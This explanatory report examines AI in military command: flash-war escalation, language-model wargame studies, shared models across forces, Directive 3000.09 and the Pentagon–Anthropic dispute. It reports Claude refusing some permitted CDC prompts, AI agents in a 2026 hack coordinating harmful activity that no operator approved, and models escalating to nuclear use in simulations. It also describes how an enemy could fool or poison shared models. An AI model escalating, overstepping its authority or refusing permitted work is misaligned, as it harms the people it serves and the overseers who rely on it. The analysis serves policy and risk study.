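Supervising weapons as a group takes fewer people than supervising each one. One person might authorise attacks on a particular column of vehicles and be able to recall every drone at once. However, the supervisor pays less attention to each vehicle, and the recall order still depends on a working communications link. Group supervision is most suitable when the targets are similar and close together, as in a tank column on an empty road. In a town, the vehicles may differ in ways that matter legally, so one approval for the whole group would skip the most important check, which is whether each vehicle is a lawful target.

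These limits make human control feasible in more cases than the military argument implies, but a government that accepts them may lose some battles to an enemy that doesn't, particularly under heavy jamming.

### Flash wars

If both sides use fast automated weapons, their systems may react to each other before anyone understands what is happening. In Foreign Policy (2018), Scharre called the result a "flash war", by analogy with the flash crashes in which automated trading sends share prices plunging within minutes.

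A flash war might begin with one side's drones moving closer to a border to get a better view. The other side's software classifies the movement as preparation for an attack and switches on its jammers. The first side's software classifies the jamming as a hostile act and fires at the jammers, and the second side's weapons fire back. Each system might have followed its instructions correctly, even though neither government wanted to fight.

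A simple model shows how speed affects escalation. Suppose each side answers with 1.2 times the force of the other's last move. After 13 moves, the force is about 10.7 times what it was at the start. If people take an hour over each move, this takes 13 hours, long enough for two presidents to telephone each other. If machines take a second, it takes 13 seconds. But if each side answers with only 0.8 times the force, the exchange dies down, and it does so faster between machines. The escalation therefore comes from the instructions about how much force to use, and speed leaves people less time to notice this.

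The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania proposes borrowing the "circuit breakers" that stock markets adopted after the flash crash of 2010, which halt trading in a share when its price moves too sharply. Scharre also supports circuit breakers, but he points out that the idea is difficult to transfer to war, where nobody can call a timeout. An exchange can halt trading for everyone at once, but a country that halts its own weapons cannot halt its enemy's, and may suffer for it.

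Physical limits also make a flash war less likely than the analogy suggests. Trades are electronic, but drones have to fly to their targets, and launchers run out of missiles. According to Rodriguez's summary of the interview, Scharre expects the fastest and most dangerous adoption of AI in cyberwarfare, which already moves at machine speed without the same logistical limits. On land, a flash war is most plausible where both sides already have armed systems within range of each other.

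A pause also makes more sense before a war than during one. Rivals in a border crisis usually want to avoid an accidental war, so each might require human approval before its weapons fire first or cross the border. This would work even without an agreement, but it would give the other side the first shot. The Modern War Institute at West Point recommends buffers, human overrides and ways of "stretching" decision time for AI in nuclear command systems. The case for accepting some delay is strongest for nuclear weapons, because a mistaken launch would do so much harm.

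Scharre wants people to control escalation because they can follow ambiguous orders. A government can tell an officer to defend the unit but not to start a war, and trust the officer to work out what that means in the situation. He is less sure that AI would understand the consequences as a person would. Rodriguez objected that modern language models, unlike older automated systems, can draw on extensive knowledge of the stakes and could perhaps reason as Petrov did about a report of only five missiles. Researchers have begun to examine how such models behave in simulated crises.

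### Language models in wargames

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the early experiments. In each game, eight AI agents, all using the same language model, each ran an imaginary country for 14 turns. They chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, with ten games for each combination, or 150 in all.

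All five models escalated to some degree, sometimes very suddenly, even in a scenario that began without a conflict. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. Nuclear attacks made up at most about 0.2% of actions for GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, but about 7% for GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. This suggests that such training can make a large difference. These models are now several generations old, and Rivera and colleagues called the study a proof of concept. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) later reported promising results from two simple changes meant to reduce escalation in a similar game.

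*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a more detailed game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both players assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. They then announced what they would do and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

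At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of games. In 76%, a player at least threatened a strategic nuclear attack. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when they were losing. (King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses the same percentage for threats, because both sides also made nuclear threats or displays in 95% of games.)

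Deadlines seemed to change GPT-5.2's behaviour. In games without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75%. Lack of time is the usual reason for handing a decision to a machine, so a model that seemed restrained in unhurried tests might be much less so when an army most wanted to rely on it. However, Payne acknowledges that only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed.

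The game's rules also encouraged escalation. The player who took the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and gaining enough territory won the game. Random accidents, which occurred in 86% of games, could only make an action more aggressive. Both times GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war, it had chosen a less aggressive action that an accident escalated. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

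*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reports a different result from a game with fewer constraints. The two analysts, from the US nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, let AI players set their own goals and describe their moves freely. The players found ways out of a border crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after the researchers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson suspect that game objectives cause much of the escalation in such experiments. Because they ran each version only a few times, they say they cannot rule out a bias in the models.

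Panda and Reddie (2026) offer another explanation in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*. Models learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which covers threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed. Officials discuss their doubts in private, so models cannot learn from them. Both explanations could be correct, since an instruction to win may lead a model to draw on what it has read about threats.

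Running the same model more often would not settle the matter because, as League and Dawson point out, every copy has the same biases, and a thousand games would only measure them more precisely. Models may also repeat history instead of responding to the situation. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game.

The largest of these studies, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found much less nuclear use. It collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers from eight models. In the crisis scenarios, each model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, but chose nuclear threats in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

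Part of the difference from Payne's 95% comes from what the researchers counted. Games in Payne's tournament averaged about 31 decisions, counting both players. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it. That is still far below 95%, and the rules and scenarios of Payne's game could help explain the remaining gap.

Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The study had no human answers for comparison, so it can't show whether officers would be more consistent or more cautious. A multiple-choice question also leaves out much of what a real adviser could do, such as ask for more information or suggest a private message to the other side.

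Small differences in wording can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a country that could destroy a defenceless opponent without fear of retaliation. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of English runs and no Japanese runs. Five of the nine models recommended launching in most runs in every language. The prompt presented the decision as a move in an academic game and told the models that the country's leaders expected to win, so the absolute rates are weak evidence of how often models would recommend a launch in a real crisis.

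The changes between versions are more informative. When Touchent added an instruction to do all the analysis in English, Claude Sonnet's launch rate in the same scenario rose from 40% to 93%. When the same English prompt included an instruction to reason in Japanese instead, the rate was 37%. An armed force that tested a model under one set of instructions and deployed it under another could be badly wrong about what the model would recommend. Every copy of the model might also change in the same way at once.

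## How far have armed forces joined their weapons under shared AI systems?

No public evidence shows that any armed force has let one AI order attacks by a large share of its offensive weapons, though much of this work is secret and an exception could exist. Armed forces do already share data and planning software widely, and some now use copies of the same AI model in many places. How much of a force relies on one model matters if a small change in instructions can alter the advice of every copy.

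### Four kinds of sharing

Phrases like "AI-enabled command" can refer to four quite different arrangements:

- A shared data network passes information between units. A drone films a rocket launcher, and the picture appears on an artillery battery's screen. The gunners or their commander decide what to do about it.
- Shared planning software also suggests what to do. It might rank the launcher above other targets and propose which battery should fire. This is a decision-support system, and many headquarters can use the same one.
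- One model in many units means that thousands of drones, or dozens of computer programs, run copies of the same trained AI. The copies may have no connection to each other, but they tend to make the same mistakes.
- One AI with authority to fire sends attack orders to many weapons, and no person approves them.

Consolidation requires an AI system to have authority over weapons. Copies of one model count as a consolidated system if they can choose and attack targets and together control a large share of the force's offensive weapons. A data network or planning program lacks that authority while people still give the orders.

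Turning planning software into an AI with authority to fire can take little technical work. If the software already sends approved plans to the launchers, its owner could remove the approval step by changing a permission. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a force would need years of engineering to put its weapons under a single AI system or only a change of settings.

### Maven and other American systems

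Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control is the Pentagon's main effort to build a shared data network. It aims to send data from a sensor in any service to a weapon in any other, so that a navy ship could fire at something an air force plane had detected. Commanders order the attack using the information the network carries.

The Maven Smart System, from the American company Palantir, is shared planning software. In 2024 a five-year contract allowed the Pentagon to extend it to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations (Albon, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, 2024). By September 2026 it had more than 100,000 users (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). The Marine Corps then expanded its licence on 1 October (Vincent, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account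 access*, 2026) and opened the system to all its commands (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026).

Many of those users probably never see a proposed target, because Maven now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, *Cameron Stanley*, 2026). A better sign of dependence is that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" of the military's data analysis systems, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief (Croxton, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, 2026). A fault in Maven would now affect all the staff who once worked with different tools. Admiral Cooper said during the Iran campaign that officers still give the orders to attack.

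The Pentagon also supplies general-purpose language models to many of its offices, partly through a platform called GenAI.mil. One is Claude, made by the American company Anthropic. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California records that defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using a dedicated version, Claude Gov, through the platforms of partner companies, and contractors have built Claude into some of their own products. Many units therefore share one model, but they are mostly offices and programs, not weapons. There is no public evidence that a general-purpose model has authority to fire.

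Projects for directing swarms come closest to giving one AI authority over many weapons. Under its Replicator programme, the Pentagon bought separate software for connecting drones to each other and for coordinating large groups of them. In January 2026 its Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, opened a prize contest for software that turns a commander's plain-language orders into instructions for many drones. If the commander names the target and the software only divides up the work, a person has ordered the attack. But almost the same software could find its own targets within an area the commander names, and the swarm may then count as a very large lethal autonomous weapon.

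### One command for American drones

On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which will bring the US military's scattered drone efforts together under a four-star officer. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes his promise to "fuse procurement with operations at scale". Putting these efforts under one officer does not mean putting the weapons under one AI system. Each service will set up its own component, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

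The officials setting up the Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command want it to start work by 1 October 2027 and plan to send President Trump their choice of commander by 7 January (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A new unified command also needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress does not act in time.

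The command will have a human commander and human staff, so it does not put weapons under one AI. It could still make shared software more common, because one organisation with great influence over what the services buy may prefer one product. Hegseth had already moved in that direction in July by creating a single portfolio manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems, as Williams reported in *Under new management* (2026). But he has also promised to move decisions and money closer to frontline units, which could lead to more variety.

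### China, Israel, Ukraine and Russia

There is less public evidence about other countries, and some of it comes from their enemies. Israel's Lavender is shared planning software, and the Israeli military says a commander makes the final decision.

Ukraine's Delta system is a shared data network that combines reports from drones, satellites and soldiers on one map. Ukraine also has many weapons that run the same AI model. In 2025 the drone software company Auterion agreed to supply 33,000 kits that guide drones in the last stage of flight. Drones with these kits could all share a fault in recognising vehicles, but pilots choose the targets. The Hornet drone, which can apparently find trucks on its own, comes closer to putting many weapons under a single AI system if its numbers keep growing.

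Ukrainian military intelligence has described a Russian drone, the V2U, that searches for and selects targets using onboard AI. If this is accurate, software chooses the target on at least some flights, but that wouldn't mean that one AI directs the drones as a group.

The Pentagon's annual reports on China describe a concept called "multi-domain precision warfare", in which networks and AI would find weak points in an enemy's forces and help several services strike them together. This would combine a shared data network with planning software. The reports describe China's ambition as the United States, a rival, understands it, and they contain little about who would approve each strike.

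| System | What the force shares | Who orders an attack, on public accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (US) | Data network | Commanders |
| Maven Smart System (US) | Planning software | Commanders |
| Claude Gov (US) | One model in many units | People; the model has no known authority to fire |
| Lavender (Israel) | Planning software | Commanders, according to the Israeli military |
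| Delta (Ukraine) | Data network | Commanders and crews |
| Drone guidance kits (Ukraine) | One model in many units | The pilot who marks the target |
| V2U drone (Russia) | Probably one model in many units | Apparently the software, on some flights |
| Multi-domain precision warfare (China) | Planned data network and planning software | Unclear |

### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Ash Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in 2012, and the Biden administration revised it in 2023, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Michael Horowitz, who by then ran the Pentagon office responsible for it, told Breaking Defense that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

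The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the US government said the appropriate level can differ between weapons, settings and even functions of the same weapon. People can exercise judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling it by hand. This is much looser than Article 36's demand for control over individual attacks, because one decision to launch could cover several attacks.

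Some other requirements are more concrete. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) lists training on a system's limits in realistic conditions and an interface that is "readily understandable to trained operators". AGORA's summary of *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* adds that people must be able to intervene if a weapon starts operating in unintended ways.

Senior officials must also approve weapons with a high degree of autonomy before formal development begins and again before the military fields them. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons and some supervised defences, such as a ship's guns against incoming missiles, from this review. The deputy secretary can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need" (quoted in Breaking Defense).

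Nobody outside the Pentagon can tell how well the review works. The department once said that no weapon had needed to go through it. Breaking Defense pointed out that either no programme had met the criteria or officials had granted waivers. Later statements were more ambiguous, and officials would not discuss which weapons had been or would be subject to review (DefenseScoop, 2023).

The directive is also better suited to individual weapons than to shared command. If an officer approves a planning program's targets for a thousand missiles, each missile is exempt because it is semi-autonomous, and the program isn't covered because it is decision-support software. Neither the missiles nor the program would trigger a senior review, even if the officer approved every target in seconds. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking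 it, as a weapon system. That would close much of the gap, but it could also require a small group of senior officials to review a large amount of ordinary software.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. One purpose, as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the yearly review is also meant to ensure that autonomous weapons operate within the chain of command.

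In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a revision shortened testing or limited commanders' judgment. Faster updates are reasonable because the 2023 text predates most military use of language models, but the risk Gallego describes depends on what the Pentagon removes. The 90 days ended on 3 September, and no revised text seems to have been public by early December, though the Pentagon could have issued one without publishing it.

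Some senators want to set limits in law, which the Pentagon could not change on its own. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, 2026). The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026) proposed requirements for reviewing and verifying autonomous weapons. A Senate panel had approved rules on the subject by July, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

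### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, one of its AI suppliers, fought publicly over who sets the limits on autonomous weapons. Anthropic had allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but its terms prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon used Claude.

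In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a wider deployment on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave both practical and values-based reasons for the proposed limits. The company thought Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. Amodei wrote to the Pentagon that the limits were based on knowledge of how the models behave and fail, and that the company was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. Anthropic also argued that dropping the limits would undermine the purpose its founders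 created it for, and that some uses of AI can damage democracy.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and praised Claude's capabilities, but said that other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold "any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might endanger military systems. Alternatively, the department might obtain Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to supply what national security needs.

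Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with it. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

The government's best argument is that elected leaders and the officers under them should make military decisions, because they answer for those decisions and a company does not. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Attorney General Todd Blanche's claim that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief, "not a tech company". *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, adds that if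 an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product, commanders cannot be sure what they will be able to do with it.

Under "all lawful uses", the limits on autonomous weapons would be the law of armed conflict and Directive 3000.09. The directive applies to every supplier, which is an advantage over terms that each company negotiates privately. But the Pentagon can rewrite the directive, whereas it would have needed Anthropic's consent to change the contract. The two sides might not even have agreed on which weapons the contract covered. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues that the push to build AI into weapons has exposed disagreement about what "autonomous weapons" means.

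### What the courts decided

Hegseth had used two different laws against Anthropic, so the company filed two cases in March. They ended in opposite results.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) quotes the key phrase of her ruling. Lin found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair process before acting. The government had first argued that Anthropic might interfere with its models after delivery, but later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic had no access that would let it interfere. She also thought the threat to use the Defense Production Act was inconsistent with a real fear of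 sabotage, since that law would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. She accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, was more sympathetic to the Pentagon. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing military AI supplies during a war, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

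On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Writing for the majority, Judge Gregory Katsas cited the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations (quoted in Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority also rejected the retaliation claim that Lin had accepted.

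Anthropic's lack of access does not fully answer Katsas's worry, because a model's training can lead it to refuse a request even if nobody at the company intervenes. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. An army would not want to discover such a refusal during an attack. But every language model can behave unexpectedly, so this risk is a stronger reason to test all of them and keep a backup than to single out one company.

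On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. The D.C. Circuit's decision lets the Pentagon exclude Claude from its supply chain. Lin's ruling blocked both wider measures, Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order barring contractors from doing any business with the company.

### What other laboratories accepted

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced an agreement with the Pentagon as Anthropic's deadline passed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement included a ban on domestic mass surveillance and "human responsibility for the use of force", including for autonomous weapons. He added that the Pentagon already reflected these principles in law and policy. If the limit on weapons only follows policy, it will loosen or tighten when the Pentagon revises Directive 3000.09. Elon Musk's xAI accepted the "all lawful"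 standard for classified work.

Other suppliers have little room to negotiate different terms, because Hegseth's January order applies to every AI contract. Trump's June memorandum went further. According to Small Wars Journal, it requires contracts to bar vendors from disabling or degrading essential systems without federal approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" contrary to the policy, though they can grant waivers of up to a year.

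### How many suppliers the US military depends on

In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office made agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which all develop advanced general-purpose models. Excluding Anthropic leaves three of the four. The department has many other AI vendors, as Hegseth said, but most of them do not train models of this kind, and some build their products on models from the same few companies.

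The four companies' real shares of the work are not public, but if they were equal, losing one company would raise each remaining share from 25% to about 33%. Some of the suppliers also have a say in future policy. In September, Hegseth announced Project Meridian, a Pentagon study of future warfare. Its directors include Musk, whose AI company is now called SpaceXAI, and Palmer Luckey, co-founder of the weapons maker Anduril.

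Planning software is even more concentrated, since one company's program serves more than 100,000 people. A military can connect that program to models from several suppliers, which protects the military if one model fails but not if the program itself fails.

The Pentagon's dealings with Anthropic suggest that changing suppliers is slow. The Pentagon declared Claude a security risk with immediate effect, but gave its staff until early September to remove the model and required Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months. In late August, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on a newer model, Mythos, in several sensitive areas.

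## Why would a military avoid putting its offensive weapons under one AI?

Replacing a model that directed most of a country's missiles would be much harder than removing Claude from the Pentagon's offices, especially during a war. Armed forces still have good reasons to want a single system in charge, and the military objections mostly concern its rare failures.

### The case for a single system

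Military doctrine has long favoured unity of command, the principle that one person should direct all the forces pursuing the same aim. Separate commanders duplicate work, leave gaps and sometimes attack each other's forces. In March 2003, the day after an American Patriot battery shot down the British Tornado, a US F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked onto his aircraft. He destroyed the radar but killed nobody (Scharre, 2016, *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*). A system that controlled the battery and had the F-16's position could have prevented the attack.

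One system could also concentrate force better. Suppose ten formations each choose one of ten equally valuable targets without consulting each other. The chance that nobody picks a given target is 0.9^10, or 35%, so on average three or four targets escape while several formations attack the same ones. A single planner would send one formation to each target. It could also time their missiles to arrive together. An enemy that can shoot down 50 missiles at a time can stop ten separate salvos of 30, but if all 300 arrive at once, 250 get through.

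Divided responsibility causes problems even in peacetime. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study of the American nuclear command system, argues that too many organisations share responsibility for modernising it, which makes it harder to set priorities and work towards a common goal. A force with one AI would have only one system to test, repair and protect.

Most of these gains do not require giving an AI authority to fire. Planning software can divide the targets among ten formations and set the time of arrival while ten commanders still decide whether to attack. The F-16 pilot and the Patriot crew needed shared information about where friendly forces were. Giving an AI authority to fire mainly adds speed once an attack has begun, because it could redirect the remaining missiles within seconds if the first ones missed. That speed is useful, but its value is limited for a force that can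 choose when to attack.

### One fault, many weapons

A military could put its weapons under one AI in two ways, and each fails differently. If a central AI sends orders to every unit, it is a single point of failure, and the whole force stops when it does. If every unit carries its own copy of one model, a broken computer affects only one unit, but a flaw in the model can cause a common-mode failure, in which one fault disables or misdirects many units at once.

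The Ariane 5 rocket failed on its first flight in 1996 because its main and backup guidance computers ran the same faulty software, as Downer (2009) explains in *When Failure is an Option*. The software produced a number too large for the main computer to handle, so that computer shut down and passed control to the backup. The backup got the same result and shut down a few milliseconds later. The rocket swerved and broke apart with four satellites on board. An identical backup would have helped if one computer had a loose wire, but it could not protect against a mistake in the software.

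Scharre's 2016 report applies the same reasoning to weapons. The damage a faulty autonomous weapon can do depends on what it carries, how fast it fires, how far it can travel and how long people take to stop it. Since identical weapons share their software flaws, a commander has to add up the possible damage from every weapon of that type in use. For example, if a fault makes each drone fire both of its missiles at the wrong vehicles before anyone can intervene, a thousand drones make 2,000 wrongful attacks. Scharre warns that, at worst, large numbers of weapons could attack their own side, which he calls "mass fratricide".

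People make fatal mistakes too, but Scharre thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of them would make the same mistake. He is broadly right, although training can give many people the same bad habit. After the Patriot accidents, an Army investigation criticised the operators' culture of "trusting the system without question". The two shootdowns were among only 11 Patriot engagements during the invasion, a terrible rate, but each time the crews regained control before the battery could fire at more aircraft.

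In the 2026 Hugging Face hack, hundreds of AI agents coordinated harmful activity that no operator had approved, and few refused, according to *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026). The paper cites the hack as a warning that near-identical agents can "fail as one". The agents did not control weapons, but the case gives reason to doubt that some copies of a model would stop the others from doing wrong.

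*AI and Autonomy in War*, from CNA, an American research organisation that advises the military, finds a low risk of fratricide and civilian casualties from the problems people commonly fear with autonomy, because armed forces use weapons as part of a larger process. That is reasonable for one autonomous weapon when people plan its use and check the results, but it is less reassuring about putting offensive weapons under one AI, which would hand much of that process to the same system.

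### Ten formations

Giving each formation its own AI makes it much less likely that the whole force fails at once, though single formations can still fail. For example, suppose a force has ten formations, and each formation's AI has a 1% chance per year of a grave fault, independent of the others. The chance that all ten fail in the same year is 0.01^10, or 1 in 10^20. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%.

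If one AI with the same 1% risk directs the whole force, a failure occurs in only 1% of years, but all ten formations fail together. The expected number of failed formations is 10 × 1% = 0.1 a year in both cases.

Separate AIs are rarely independent in practice. Suppose ten AIs each have a 1% chance of a fault in a given year, and a tenth of that risk comes from a model they all share. A fault in the model then causes all ten to fail in about 0.1% of years. This is about 10^17 times as likely as all ten failing if their faults were independent, even though each AI is just as reliable in both cases.

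| Arrangement | Years with at least one failure | Years in which all ten fail | Expected failed formations per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent AIs | 9.6% | 1 in 10^20 | 0.1 |
| Ten AIs running the same model, a tenth of the risk shared | 8.7% | about 0.1% | 0.1 |
| One AI | 1% | 1% | 0.1 |

Separation therefore doesn't reduce the average number of failures, but it replaces a rare disaster with smaller failures that happen more often. Over 30 years, a force under one AI has a 26% chance of losing all ten formations at least once. With ten independent AIs, that chance is practically zero, but the force has a 95% chance of losing at least one formation.

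Whether this is a good trade depends on how the harm grows with the number of formations lost. Losing all ten is usually much more than ten times as bad as losing one, because nine working formations can cover for the tenth, or stop it if it attacks its own side. If it were only ten times as bad, a military could ignore the difference. Suppose it is 100 times as bad, and count the harm from losing one formation as 1. The average yearly harm is then 1 with a single AI (1% × 100), compared with about 0.1 with ten independent AIs and 0.19 with ten that share a tenth of their risk.

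On these numbers, the single AI would need a yearly fault risk below 0.1% to do better than the ten independent ones. It might be somewhat more reliable, since the force could spend its whole testing budget on one system. But testers would struggle to prove that the risk was so low, because a system with a 0.1% yearly risk fails only about once in a thousand years of operation. Downer notes that engineers rely on calculations about backups partly because tests cannot demonstrate extremely low failure rates.

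In this example, dividing the weapons among several AIs increases the risk if a single failure is already a catastrophe. Suppose one formation's mistaken attack could start a nuclear war. The chance of such an attack in a given year would be 9.6% with ten separate AIs that each have authority to fire, compared with 1% with a single AI. A government worried about accidental launch therefore needs to require several parties to agree before any missile is launched, rather than divide its missiles among ten systems that can each launch alone.

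### One prize for an enemy

Those calculations treat faults as accidents, but an enemy can look for a fault, keep it secret and exploit it on the first day of a war. The more weapons one AI directs, the more an enemy gains by finding a fault in it. Scharre expects adversaries to have strong incentives to hack autonomous weapons and turn them on friendly forces.

Some military systems have been easy to break into. A 2018 report by the US Government Accountability Office, quoted by Stanford researcher Lauren Borja, found that testers using "relatively simple tools and techniques" took control of new weapon systems and operated largely undetected. The report predates most current military AI, so it does not show how secure today's systems are.

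An enemy may be able to stop the weapons from firing without breaking into the AI system. If it discovers that the model mistakes a certain painted pattern for an ambulance, it can paint that pattern on its rocket launchers, and every copy of the model may hold its fire. It might also corrupt the data or software updates that the copies share. Shanahan (2025), a retired American general, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that errors from enemy manipulation could spread across connected systems, especially without close human supervision.

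Scharre points out that a soldier ordered to attack friendly forces may dismiss the order as an enemy trick. The machines he was considering in 2016 could not question an order, but current language models can. However, a trick that works on one copy of a model is likely to work on the others, while ten officers would probably react in different ways.

A single system does have one security advantage, because a force can concentrate its best defences on it. Ten systems give an enemy ten ways in, and if they share a network, an enemy who breaks into the weakest may be able to reach the others. Separation helps only if an intruder who has broken into one system must start again with the next. That requires separate networks, access codes and maintenance staff, which cost money.

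### Cut links and local judgement

A central AI needs to receive reports from its units and send them orders. Jammers can block radio, and Hays notes that China and Russia are fielding weapons that threaten satellites. A unit that loses contact can stop, follow its last orders or let an onboard copy of the AI take over.

If jamming cuts a weapon's link to the central AI, the weapon can stop, follow its last orders, or run an onboard copy of the AI. Stopping lets an enemy disable the weapon by jamming it, and the last orders may be wrong an hour later. An onboard copy keeps the weapon fighting, but the copies then act on different information. The force loses much of the coordination that justified putting its weapons under one AI, while keeping the flaws that all the copies share.

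Armies faced a similar problem long before AI, and many adopted mission command, in which a commander gives subordinates an aim and lets them choose how to reach it. In *Command in War* (1985), the historian Martin van Creveld argued that the most successful armies had given subordinate commanders considerable freedom. A commander who lacks information can either try to gather and process more of it or organise the force so that units need less direction from above, and van Creveld favoured the second option. Central control may make the generals more certain, but it leaves units less able to respond to what they encounter. On the Somme in 1916, British generals planned the attack in detail and then largely lost touch with the troops who had advanced beyond the telephone lines.

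AI strengthens the case for gathering more information, because no headquarters in 1916 or 1985 could examine every picture from every sensor within seconds. Van Creveld's history is therefore weaker evidence about a force whose communications links work, but it remains strong evidence about a force whose links fail or whose central data is out of date.

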